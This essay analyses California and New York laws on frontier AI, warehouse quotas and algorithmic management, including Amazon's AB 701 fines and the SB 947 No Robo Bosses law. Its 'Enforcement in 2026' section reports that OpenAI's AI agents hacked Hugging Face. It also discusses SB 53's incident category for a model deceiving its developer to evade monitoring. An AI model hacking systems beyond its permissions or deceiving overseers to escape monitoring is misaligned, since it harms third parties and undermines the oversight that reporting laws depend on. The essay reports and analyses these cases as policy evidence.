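The national AFL-CIO signed the 2023 letter that criticised the British summit for its focus on frontier risk. Two years later, its California federation supported a law devoted to that risk. The positions are compatible, since the letter never asked governments to ignore frontier models. The federation's support is hard to reconcile with the idea that organised labour sees catastrophic-risk laws as a rival to its own bills. However, it doesn't show how much the unions cared about SB 53, because adding a name to a list of supporters takes little effort.

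SB 53 gives labour a small formal role. It sets up a 14-member group to plan a public computing cluster and reserves three seats for unions whose members the technology affects. The group begins work only if the state funds it, and it has no authority over workplace software.

### The case for a narrow law

The legislature left out other harms on purpose. The committee's September analysis, which legislators could read before they voted, discusses labour market disruption and privacy among the wider risks of AI. It lists bias and workforce displacement among the harms that had already happened, and calls the loss of human control and large-scale malicious use "more speculative". The bill they voted for covers only the more speculative risks.

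Their reasoning came from the expert group that Newsom had convened, which advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology. A frontier model that guides an amateur through making a new pathogen would add a danger that a search engine does not. Software that counts workers' scans adds much less to what a foreman with a stopwatch could do, and states already have labour departments to oversee how supervisors treat workers.

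SB 53 also leaves worker protections in place, since its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights. It blocks new local rules only on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it would not stop a city from limiting warehouse quotas.

This is a good defence of SB 53, as Lessig's wildfire analogy was of SB 1047. The defence fails only if the legislature neglects workplace surveillance, algorithmic management and injuries, and SB 53's text alone cannot show whether it has.

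The business groups' case against SB 53 is a reason to be wary of complaints that a bill is too narrow. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that the bill wrongly exempted small developers of dangerous models. They also asked for milder penalties and 60 days to correct violations. Like Newsom in 2024, they criticised a bill for an omission while trying to weaken its provisions.

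### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now similar to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California committee's September analysis. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with SB 53 and a newer Illinois law as measures built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The RAISE Act does not cover quotas in New York warehouses, for much the same reasons that SB 53 does not cover them in California.

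### Enforcement in 2026

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law.

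A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

SB 53 defines four types of critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three did not apply to the attack because they require physical injury or a full catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The institute thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met all of them.

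Earlier drafts would have been more likely to cover it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a loss of control that damaged property. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of the controls on it, demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

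The episode weakens the complaint that California protected people from catastrophe but neglected workers, because SB 53 is weak even on catastrophic risk. Its focus on completed, large-scale harm excludes a worker's strained back, and it also excluded an attack by hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

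In September the Midas Project made another allegation, this time over OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group accused the company of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. CBS News (2026) reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that the attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents with its models. The subpoena is a demand for information and does not establish that the company broke SB 53.

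Allegations about broken promises point to a weakness in the law's design. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. It can also weaken its existing framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute had warned in July that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

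*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step meant mainly to collect evidence for later laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead Newsom's expert group, so he is partly judging his own approach. The paper accepts that California needs to ensure that serious incidents are reported. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

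## Warehouse quota laws in California and New York

California limited speed quotas in warehouses with AB 701 in 2021, three years before its legislature passed SB 1047. AB 701 and two later New York acts address the injuries at Amazon much more directly than any frontier-model law does. They regulate how employers make people work, so they apply even to a company that uses no AI.

### The gap in federal safety law

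Federal law barely regulates the pace of work. OSHA deals with most hazards through detailed standards, such as its rules on machine guards, but it has no standard on repetitive work or speed. In November 2000 it issued an ergonomics standard that would have required employers to act when a job caused musculoskeletal disorders. Congress repealed the standard in March 2001 under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars OSHA from reissuing it in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

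OSHA can still use the general duty clause of the 1970 federal safety act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. The agency has to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. Each of these is harder to prove for work pace than for a missing machine guard. Three hundred reaches an hour may injure one picker's shoulder over several months and leave another picker unharmed, and the employer can attribute the injury to the worker's age or an earlier injury.

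Washington State relied on its own version of this duty in a case over Amazon's Kent warehouse and lost before the state's review board in 2024. According to HR Grapevine (2024), a win for the state would have forced Amazon to change its operations and could have led to more scrutiny in other states.

Federal penalties are also small for a company of Amazon's size. The maximum for a serious violation was $16,131 in 2024 and rose to $16,550 in January 2025. Wilful or repeated violations can cost ten times as much. In December 2024, Amazon settled federal ergonomics cases at ten sites for $145,000 and agreed to company-wide ergonomic measures. Those measures may do more good than the fine, but OSHA got them by negotiation and has no standard on work pace that it could enforce against Amazon.

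Federal law doesn't give adult workers a right to meal or rest breaks, so any protection against a quota that leaves no time for lunch has to come from the states.

### What AB 701 requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021) applies to employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across several in the state. The count includes agency workers whose working conditions the employer controls. It also includes employees of companies under common control, so Amazon could not avoid the law by dividing a warehouse among subsidiaries. The act protects "nonexempt" employees, broadly those entitled to overtime pay. It covers general warehouses, wholesalers and online retailers, but not farm-product warehouses.

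The act defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work within a set time, where a worker may be disciplined for falling short. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* gives the example of 200 packages an hour. It also counts a requirement to clear every package from a conveyor belt as a quota, so the definition can cover warehouses where a machine sets the pace and there is no written number.

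When employers hire a worker, they must give the worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and any discipline for falling short.

The act also bans quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following state safety rules. Time for the toilet includes a reasonable time to walk there. An employer may not punish a worker for missing an unlawful or undisclosed quota.

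The hypothetical picker described earlier, for example, worked at 104 items an hour, lost half an hour to a toilet break and a heavy box, and was flagged for averaging 97.5 against a quota of 100. Suppose the toilet break took 18 minutes and the box took 12. At 104 items an hour, the picker can handle the required 800 items with about 18 minutes to spare, so the toilet break alone would not have caused the flag.

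The flag therefore depends on how the 12 minutes with the box are counted. Under AB 701, anything a worker does to comply with safety rules counts as productive time. If a safety rule required two people to lift the box, the employer would have to give credit for those minutes. The simplest way is to leave them out of the calculation, which gives 780 items in 7.8 hours, or exactly 100 an hour. If no rule required a second person, the picker's help was voluntary and the flag stays.

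AB 701 protects workers' breaks better than it protects them from injury while they work, because it sets no maximum speed. A warehouse could require 300 picks an hour, well above the 216 that Amazon's Project Elderwand team set as a limit for the lower back, as long as workers could take their breaks and follow the safety rules. California also has a regulation on repetitive motion injuries, but it applies only after a doctor has diagnosed such injuries in more than one employee doing identical work within 12 months.

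Workers who believe a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can request a description of it and their own speed data from the last 90 days, which they can use to challenge the quota. The employer has 21 days to respond, but an employer that doesn't track speed has no speed data to provide. Former employees can make only one request.

The law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a complaint about a quota or the worker's first data request of the year, and the employer has to rebut that presumption. This rule protects every nonexempt worker in a covered warehouse, while SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects a small number of risk staff at AI companies.

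Workers can sue for an order making the employer comply, and can recover their legal fees if they win. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate and issue fines. Other state agencies must alert the commissioner when a warehouse or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the industry average. At the 2023 national average of 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, the threshold would be 7.2. Amazon's company-wide rate of 6.54 would not have reached it, partly because Amazon's own injuries raise the average, although individual warehouses could. An alert only requires the commissioner to decide whether an investigation is appropriate.

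SHRM reported that opponents argued that a quota forcing workers to break safety rules was already illegal, and that the law might push warehouses out of California. The first objection is partly right, because the ban mostly repeats existing rules on breaks and safety. But the requirement to disclose quotas was new, and a worker can't easily challenge a quota that the employer has never written down. The second objection is less convincing for Amazon, which says it delivers quickly because it stores products close to customers.

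### New York's two acts

New York copied much of AB 701 in its Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2022. Organised labour, including the Teamsters, was a major force behind the act, according to Management Memo. The signed version applied to employers with 100 workers at one warehouse or 500 across the state. Amendments in March 2023 raised the statewide threshold to 1,000, the same as California's, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act Requires Covered Employers to Disclose Quotas* (2023). The act took effect that June, four months later than planned.

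Employers must describe their quotas in writing and give current and former workers their speed data on request. They may not discipline anyone solely for missing an undisclosed quota or one that leaves no time for proper breaks (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From ‘Unreasonable Quotas’ Goes Into Effect*, 2023). They also cannot fire workers for reporting violations, according to Newsday.

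New York, unlike California, also lets workers request six months of aggregate speed data on similar employees at the same site. This is useful where an employer ranks workers against each other, because a worker's score then depends on how fast everyone else was, and their own data is of limited use.

The legislature was already considering injuries in 2022. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* compared 4.0 serious injuries per 100 full-time warehouse workers in 2020 with 1.7 in private industry as a whole. They also stated that reducing pace, package weights and stressful postures can make musculoskeletal injuries rarer and less severe. The findings recommended a full ergonomics programme, but the 2022 act did not require one.

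The Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which Hochul signed in December 2024, made such a programme compulsory from June 2025 for employers of the same size. They must have a qualified ergonomist check jobs that involve handling goods for risk factors for musculoskeletal disorders, including rapid pace, forceful lifting, repetition and awkward posture. They must then correct the risks, train workers, involve them in the programme, and meet standards for on-site medical care.

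New York requires an employer to address the problem when its ergonomist finds that a job's pace is hurting workers. This requirement goes much further than AB 701, because an employer can violate it even if every worker takes every break. It also goes further than a duty to assess risk, which Amazon could have met while rejecting its own teams' remedies.

The act still leaves employers a lot of discretion. They choose the ergonomist, and the law sets no maximum number of picks. An employer might respond to a finding about pace by raising a shelf or rotating jobs. Those can be good remedies, as Amazon's trial of job rotation suggested, but a state inspector would have to judge, job by job, whether they were enough. Washington State's case failed on a similar question. New York's inspectors at least start from a written evaluation that identifies the risks.

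Oregon and Washington have adopted similar rules, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, and a bill introduced in Congress in May 2024 proposed to extend them nationwide.

### California's fines against Amazon

According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report*, the office began enforcement in September and October 2022 by writing to 1,105 employers that the law probably covered. Only 361 replied. By late December, investigators had visited 654 of the others and made 550 requests for documents.

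Workers and members of the public had meanwhile sent in 168 reports of violations. Of these, 93 alleged that a quota conflicted with safety rules, 87 that it prevented people from using the toilet, 75 that it cost them meal breaks, and 68 that the employer had not described the quota. Many reports made more than one of these allegations. The office received only two complaints of retaliation.

AB 701 also required the commissioner to report on quotas at warehouses with above-average injury rates. A year after the law took effect, the commissioner's office had a list of warehouses with high injury rates but no quota data for them, so the state could not say whether the most dangerous warehouses also had the highest quotas.

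In the largest case, in May 2024, the commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 over its warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. 404 Media reported 59,017 violations at $100 each, and KQED reported that they affected nearly 3,000 workers over almost five months. That is roughly 20 violations per worker, or about one a week.

The total is nearly six times the maximum that SB 53 allows for a single violation by an AI company, and more than 350 times the federal maximum for a serious safety violation. But Amazon had sales of about $575 billion in 2023, so on average it took in this much in less than six minutes.

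The fines were for failing to give workers written quotas, not for setting a dangerous pace, although more of the first year's reports had concerned safety than missing notices. A missing notice is much easier to prove. Amazon could comply by giving each worker a written quota without changing the pace.

Disclosure still has some value, because a worker who knows the quota can at least check whether it leaves time for a break. Carrie Stone, an Amazon worker, told CalMatters (2024) that anyone who missed their rate would get a write-up or "a verbal coaching". The commissioner's office said the missing notices had led to workers being disciplined without knowing why.

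Amazon disputed the allegations and appealed, repeating that it has no fixed quotas (Fortune, 2024). It told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that workers who have trouble finding information about their performance can always talk to a manager. The commissioner's office replied that the act's definition of a quota covers Amazon's system of comparing workers with their peers.

Amazon's answer has some merit because AB 701's definition of a quota has a weakness. It covers standards measured over a shift or less, while Amazon compares workers over a week. An employer that disciplines the slowest 5% also can't give workers a target in an advance notice, because nobody knows how fast the others will be.

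The commissioner still has the better argument. Workers describe hourly targets, photographs from inside the warehouses show them, and an hour is well within a shift. If Amazon won on this point, any employer could avoid the law by ranking its workers instead of giving them numerical targets.

Amazon was awaiting a hearing in June 2024, and neither side appears to have announced a ruling since. Until the appeal ends, the fine is only proposed, and other employers that rank their workers don't know whether they have to disclose anything.

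The state's penalties under the law totaled $7.8 million between September 2023 and June 2024, the Warehouse Worker Resource Center told the Los Angeles Times. Amazon accounted for about 76% of that total, and all other companies together accounted for about $1.9 million.

### The investigation at JFK8

New York's most prominent case concerns JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers. On 6 October 2026, a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state's labour department to investigate the company (Teamsters, *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS*, 2026). In early November, the department opened an investigation into Amazon's practices at JFK8. By then the quota law had been in force for more than three years and the ergonomics law for 17 months.

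Workers say that little has changed inside the warehouse, and that Amazon has sidestepped one of the two laws and ignored the other. Their account comes from a December 2026 article published by Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic organisation that supports the union's campaign, so this is one side of the dispute. An investigation doesn't establish that Amazon broke either law.

One of the workers, Wajdy Bzezi, injured his right hand in 2024 by repeatedly taking items from a metal shelf and knocking his hand against it. He developed trigger finger, in which a finger locks in one position. He could not work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. He is now back at JFK8, lifting heavy plastic totes, and says Amazon has refused him shorter shifts.

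A written quota would probably not have prevented this injury, because the shelf helped cause it. An ergonomist who watched the job might have noticed the repetition and the metal edge. Bzezi got hurt before the ergonomics law took effect, so his injury isn't evidence that the law failed. His return to heavy lifting is more relevant, since New York now requires Amazon to look for risks in that job and correct them. The department's investigation may show whether Amazon has done so.

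### Whether the laws have reduced injuries

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the quota laws in California or New York reduced injuries. Amazon's national injury rate fell between 2021 and 2023, but that rate combines warehouses in California with many in states that had no quota law.

Much of the data for a study of quota laws already exists, because OSHA publishes injury logs. A researcher could compare Amazon's warehouses in California with those in states without a quota law, before and after 2022. The number of reported injuries could be misleading at first, since workers who learn about their rights may report injuries they would previously have ignored, and a law that worked could then seem to make warehouses more dangerous. Injuries that keep people off work for weeks would be a better measure, because they are harder to leave unreported.

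### What this means for the critics of catastrophic-risk laws

The quota laws are strong evidence against the claim that the states with frontier-model laws left warehouse workers out. California passed AB 701 four years before SB 53, and New York passed both of its warehouse acts before the RAISE Act. Legislators had to define a quota, which has proved difficult, but they did not need to define AI or set a computing threshold.

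This order of events does not refute the distraction argument, because a legislature could pass a warehouse law in 2021 and lose interest once frontier models arrived. But the quota laws' known weaknesses have more ordinary explanations. AB 701 lacked a maximum work speed from the start, and Amazon's appeal concerns the meaning of a definition written in 2021. The Los Angeles Times reports that California has also faced criticism for failing to enforce its wage theft laws, so weak enforcement is not confined to laws about new technology.

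Competition for money is a more plausible link. SB 53 assigns its work to the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services, not to warehouse inspectors, but all of them depend on the same state budget. AB 701 included no appropriation, although the legislature could fund the work through the budget. One way to test whether the focus on catastrophic risk has hurt warehouse workers would be to check how many inspectors the Labor Commissioner has had since 2021 and whether that number changed after SB 53 passed.

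The critics have a stronger case when they say that workers remain unprotected. Pickers in Moreno Valley have had a legal right to a written quota since 2022. The state fined Amazon for not providing one, but more than two years later, the company's appeal still has no announced result. Repealing SB 53 would not speed up that appeal. Pickers would benefit more from any of three changes: a limit on repetitions, more inspectors, or a clearer definition of "quota" that covers ranking. A legislature could make all three without changing its frontier-model law.

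## California's No Robo Bosses bills, from veto to law

AB 701 limits the quotas that warehouses can set. California's two No Robo Bosses bills, both written by State Senator Jerry McNerney, deal with the next step, when software reports that a worker has fallen short and the employer decides on a punishment. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing the frontier-model law SB 53. He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on technology and work.

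The two decisions of 2025 gave critics an example of a state that guards against catastrophe while neglecting workers. Alberto Rocha of the Algorithmic Consistency Initiative argued in CalMatters' *California’s AI employment laws look tough, but they leave workers exposed* (2026) that the veto let algorithms make life-altering decisions "without meaningful guardrails". Rocha also complained that the AI laws that survived rely on incident reports and audits, which come after the damage is done, and this is a fair description of much of SB 53.

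But critics picked SB 53 and SB 7 from a longer list. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, found that Newsom had signed many privacy and AI bills that autumn and vetoed six major ones. He did treat the two bills differently, but that doesn't show that one decision led to the other.

### SB 7 and the veto

SB 7 covered decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, according to the trade publication HR Dive. It protected independent contractors as well as employees, as the National Law Review notes. Its main duties were of three kinds:

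- **Notice.** Employers would have had to tell workers about almost any automated decision system they used, including basic scheduling software, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025).
- **Human review.** Employers could not have relied solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone.
- **Banned uses.** Employers could not have used software to infer a worker's religion or other protected characteristics, or to punish workers for unionising, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports.

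Newsom wrote that he shared McNerney's concern but that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also called the bill's restrictions too broad and said it did not address misuse directly.

The objection to the notices has some force. A shop that uses software to draw up a weekly rota does not threaten anybody's livelihood, and workers may stop reading notices if they get one for every program. The complaint about misuse is weaker, because SB 7 would have banned two misuses, dismissing people without human review and guessing their religion.

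Newsom's other reason was that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency "partially covered" some of these uses, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). The agency had announced that the rules were approved on 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The rules require advance notice and risk assessments when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

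"Partially" was accurate, since an employer whose managers use a score as one input among several could fall outside the privacy rules. The rules also implement a consumer privacy law that applies to businesses, whereas SB 7 covered public employers too. Khan and Bernhardt found that the agency had already weakened its rules after the technology sector objected.

The overlap also did not stop Newsom from signing SB 947 a year later, though some employers will have to follow both that law and the privacy rules, which it leaves in force. Overlap may have been one of his concerns in 2025, but it was evidently not decisive.

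### The case on cost and burden

Opponents of SB 7 argued that it covered far too much. In a letter asking for a veto, State Senator Steven Choi warned about the bill's effect on "spreadsheets and basic data analytic applications" (Choi, 2025). He also thought it unfair that unions could waive the rules in their contracts while private businesses could not. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for listening to a "broad, diverse coalition" of opponents (CalChamber, 2025).

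The Chamber also opposed SB 947, arguing that the bill would raise costs for employers and consumers and that any misstep would lead to expensive litigation "for even the smallest of employers", according to Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*. Local governments objected that they would have to pay for compliance without state money. Aaron Avery of the California Special Districts Association said his group had asked the sponsors for examples of public employers abusing such tools and had received none.

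Avery also said that humans are mostly already involved in these decisions. If so, a duty to involve them should cost little. For an employer that has been letting software decide, the cost depends on how often it disciplines people. If a company issued 1,000 warnings a year based on software, and a manager took half an hour to check each one, the checks would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job. A company large enough to issue 1,000 warnings could afford that, though notices, records and legal advice would add to the cost.

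The risk of litigation was a more serious objection to early drafts of SB 947, which would have let workers sue. The legislature removed that provision before passing the bill.

### What SB 947 requires

SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers private companies and state and local government employers of any size. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The definition excludes calculators and databases.

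This definition covers much software that few people would call AI. The scan counter in the hypothetical warehouse probably qualifies, because it analyses data and classifies workers as fast enough or too slow. But an employer could argue that a program that only counts and divides is a calculator, and a court may have to decide.

The duties depend on how heavily the employer relies on the software. An employer may not rely "solely" on it to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on it must have a human corroborate the result. The law defines neither word, but their ordinary meanings suggest how it might apply to three dismissals:

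| How the employer decides | Likely reading | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends the dismissal letter by itself | Relies solely on software | Illegal |
| A manager dismisses a worker mainly because of the software's flags | Relies primarily on software | Legal after a human check, with a notice to the worker |
| A manager weighs a low score against months of direct observation | Relies on software only in part | No check or notice required |

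The law does not settle whether an employer has relied solely on software when a manager signs a letter without reading it. The employer arguably has, because the signature adds no judgement.

Employers have an incentive to claim that software played only a minor part. SB 947 makes that claim harder to sustain by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

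The human review is a limited check on the software. The reviewer may consult performance evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witnesses, but doesn't have to. The law also accepts corroboration from the data the software used. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it to punish the employee.

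The employee gets a separate written notice in plain language at the time of the decision. It must state that the employer primarily relied on software and that a human corroborated the result. It must also name a human contact and tell the employee about the ban on retaliation and the right to a description of the data used. It need not include the score, the target or what the reviewer checked. The law sets no deadline for providing the description and gives the employee no right of appeal.

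Each violation of SB 947 carries a $500 civil penalty. The Labor Commissioner can choose whether to enforce the law, and public prosecutors can also sue for court orders and punitive damages. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a single violation, the equivalent of 2,000 violations of SB 947. The comparison is rough because a large employer makes disciplinary decisions much more often than an AI company releases models.

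Unions can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts some software that employers need to meet federal requirements on aircraft and defence work.

### The picker, before and after

The software flags the hypothetical picker for averaging 97.5 items an hour against a quota of 100, because it gives no credit for half an hour spent taking a toilet break and helping a colleague with a heavy box. After three written warnings for such flags, the software drafts a dismissal letter.

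Before July 2027, a manager can sign that letter without asking why the rate was low. AB 701 might protect the picker if the quota left no time to take breaks or follow safety rules, but SB 947 does not yet require anyone to check the flag.

From July 2027, the three warnings and the dismissal each count as a disciplinary or termination decision, so the employer needs a human check and has to send a notice for all four. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing half hour, talk to the colleague and conclude that the flag was misleading. The employer could not then use the flag, and the picker would keep the job.

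A careless reviewer could open the scan log, confirm the average of 97.5 and approve the dismissal. This appears to satisfy the law, because the log is data that the software used. The picker would get a notice and could ask for a description of the data, but the employer would not have to reconsider.

The employer would owe $2,000 for skipping all four checks and notices if each decision counted as one violation, or $4,000 if a missing check and a missing notice counted separately. Replacing the picker might well cost more, but a company that dismisses many people a year could treat the penalty as a minor expense.

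Now suppose the employer raises the quota to 110. The picker misses it even if the software leaves out every minute spent away from the shelves. An honest reviewer would have to confirm the result, and the dismissal would be legal under SB 947. The law can correct a mistaken measurement, but it doesn't limit the speed the employer demands.

SB 947 does affect the quota indirectly. It bans employers from using an automated decision system to violate labour or safety law, so an employer whose software enforces a quota already illegal under AB 701 would break both laws. It also keeps AB 701's quota notices in force. But it adds no speed limit of its own, and a picker working at 110 items an hour can injure a shoulder without receiving a warning.

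Amazon's warehouses already had human involvement, since the manager in DuPont heard a worker's explanation for idle time and issued a written warning anyway.

The law most clearly helps people wrongly penalized by software. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes the case of a Mr Diallo, whose former manager had failed to renew his contract in a new computer system. The system locked him out of the building and his accounts. His current manager could not stop it, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company found the cause. A quick human check would have prevented this, but the final law would cover him only if he counted as an employee.

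Other mistakes fall outside the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes delivery-van cameras that marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers a bonus. Losing a bonus is arguably neither discipline nor dismissal, so the company might not have to check the footage.

### How SB 947 differs from SB 7

The Assembly committee called SB 947 a narrower version of SB 7, and that was in June 2026, before the legislature cut it further.

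| Provision | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions regulated | Hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | Discipline and dismissal |
| Notice | Of almost any automated decision system in use | After discipline or dismissal based primarily on software |
| Relying solely on software to punish workers | Banned | Banned |
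| Human check | Required | Required, but the software's own data can be enough |
| Inferring protected characteristics | Banned | Banned |
| Punishing workers for using their legal rights | Banned | Banned |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| Right of workers to sue | None | None |

Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) is the source for SB 7's penalty and its lack of a right to sue. McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026 to answer the veto's objections, according to Crowell & Moring. The largest change is to the notices, which were Newsom's main complaint. Under the bill, a worker gets a notice only when software has led to a punishment.

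This is a sensible trade for employees, who have more use for a notice about their own dismissal than for a list of every program their employer uses. But they lose the chance to question a system before their employer uses it to punish anyone. Contractors lose much more. SB 7 and the early drafts of SB 947 covered app-based drivers and delivery workers, who can lose their income when a company deactivates their account. McNerney had said that contract workers "probably need the most amount of protection".

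### Emotions, bathrooms and layoffs

The three other laws that Newsom signed with SB 947 cover narrower subjects. AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) reports that the version the Senate passed in August also let employees sue. That right could make AB 1883 easier to enforce than SB 947, because workers would not have to wait for the Labor Commissioner.

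The Chamber of Commerce warned that AB 1883 would prevent employers from using security systems that detect raised voices or distress and sound an alarm before a fight. Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, replied that employers could keep ordinary security cameras. County governments had also worried that early drafts might restrict facial recognition, but amendments narrowed the bill to emotions and neural data.

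Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, has had trouble with software that scores her empathy because her voice is hoarse. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that she called the new laws "a big win". AB 1883 may help her, but a vendor could claim that its product rates how a voice sounds and does not infer emotion. Whether that claim would succeed matters to many other workers, since monitoring of this kind was common among US firms in the OECD's survey.

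AB 1331 started as a broader limit on electronic monitoring. The 2025 version would have banned audio surveillance in break rooms and cafeterias, restricted video there, and let workers leave tracking devices behind when off duty, according to Fisher Phillips. The law Newsom signed generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. It would not have helped the worker in DuPont, because Amazon's system can measure idle time without a device in the bathroom.

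Under SB 951, when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or closure, the employer must add information about it to the advance notice that state law already requires. An earlier draft would have given displaced workers a separate 60 days' notice and the right to bid first for other jobs with the employer. The final law also requires the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring. The law should produce better data, though the data will depend on employers admitting that AI caused the layoffs.

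None of the three laws limits the pace of work or requires employers to prevent injuries. AB 1883 and AB 1331 ban particular kinds of monitoring that most people would find repugnant, but they do not restrict scanners, idle-time counters or productivity scores.

### What Newsom vetoed in 2026, and who lobbied

Unions had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed two on health care. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of Johnson's article, describes those two bills, which were still undecided that day. One would have banned replacing mental health workers with AI. The other, AB 2575, would have protected health workers from retaliation for rejecting an AI recommendation. The California Medical Association had argued that nobody was forcing staff to follow such recommendations, and that nurses might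 use the bill to override doctors.

Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. Of the bills described here, this one came closest to the 2023 letter's request for a say in decisions about AI, because unions would have heard about a system before the employer installed it. SB 947 gives workers information after a decision about them.

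The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored SB 947. Supporters included the California Nurses Association and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, joined by farm and local government groups. In a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), national AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said opponents had spent "millions of dollars" to defeat the package. According to Rocha, some large technology companies spent more than $4.6 million on lobbying in California in 2025. That total covers all their interests in the state and doesn't separate out spending on worker bills.

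The changes to SB 947 are better evidence of the opponents' influence than the money is. During the legislature's summer recess, the Chamber objected to four provisions in the draft, and legislators had changed all four by the time Newsom signed the bill.

| The Chamber's complaint | Draft of June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborating a violation may be impossible or impractical | Human reviewer must investigate independently | Human can corroborate with the software's own data |
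| Companies could not immediately drop contractors for fraud | Contractors covered | Contractors not covered |
| Giving workers their data could compromise investigations | Copy of 12 months of data | Description of the data |
| A ban on predicting behaviour would hinder fraud checks | Banned for employment decisions | Banned only for punishing workers who use their legal rights |

By June, the bill had already lost workers' right to sue and the April draft's restriction on using personal data to set pay. McNerney told Capitol Weekly that his office had made many compromises over employers' "biggest concerns". Other opponents and the governor's staff may have wanted the same changes, so the Chamber was not necessarily responsible for all of them.

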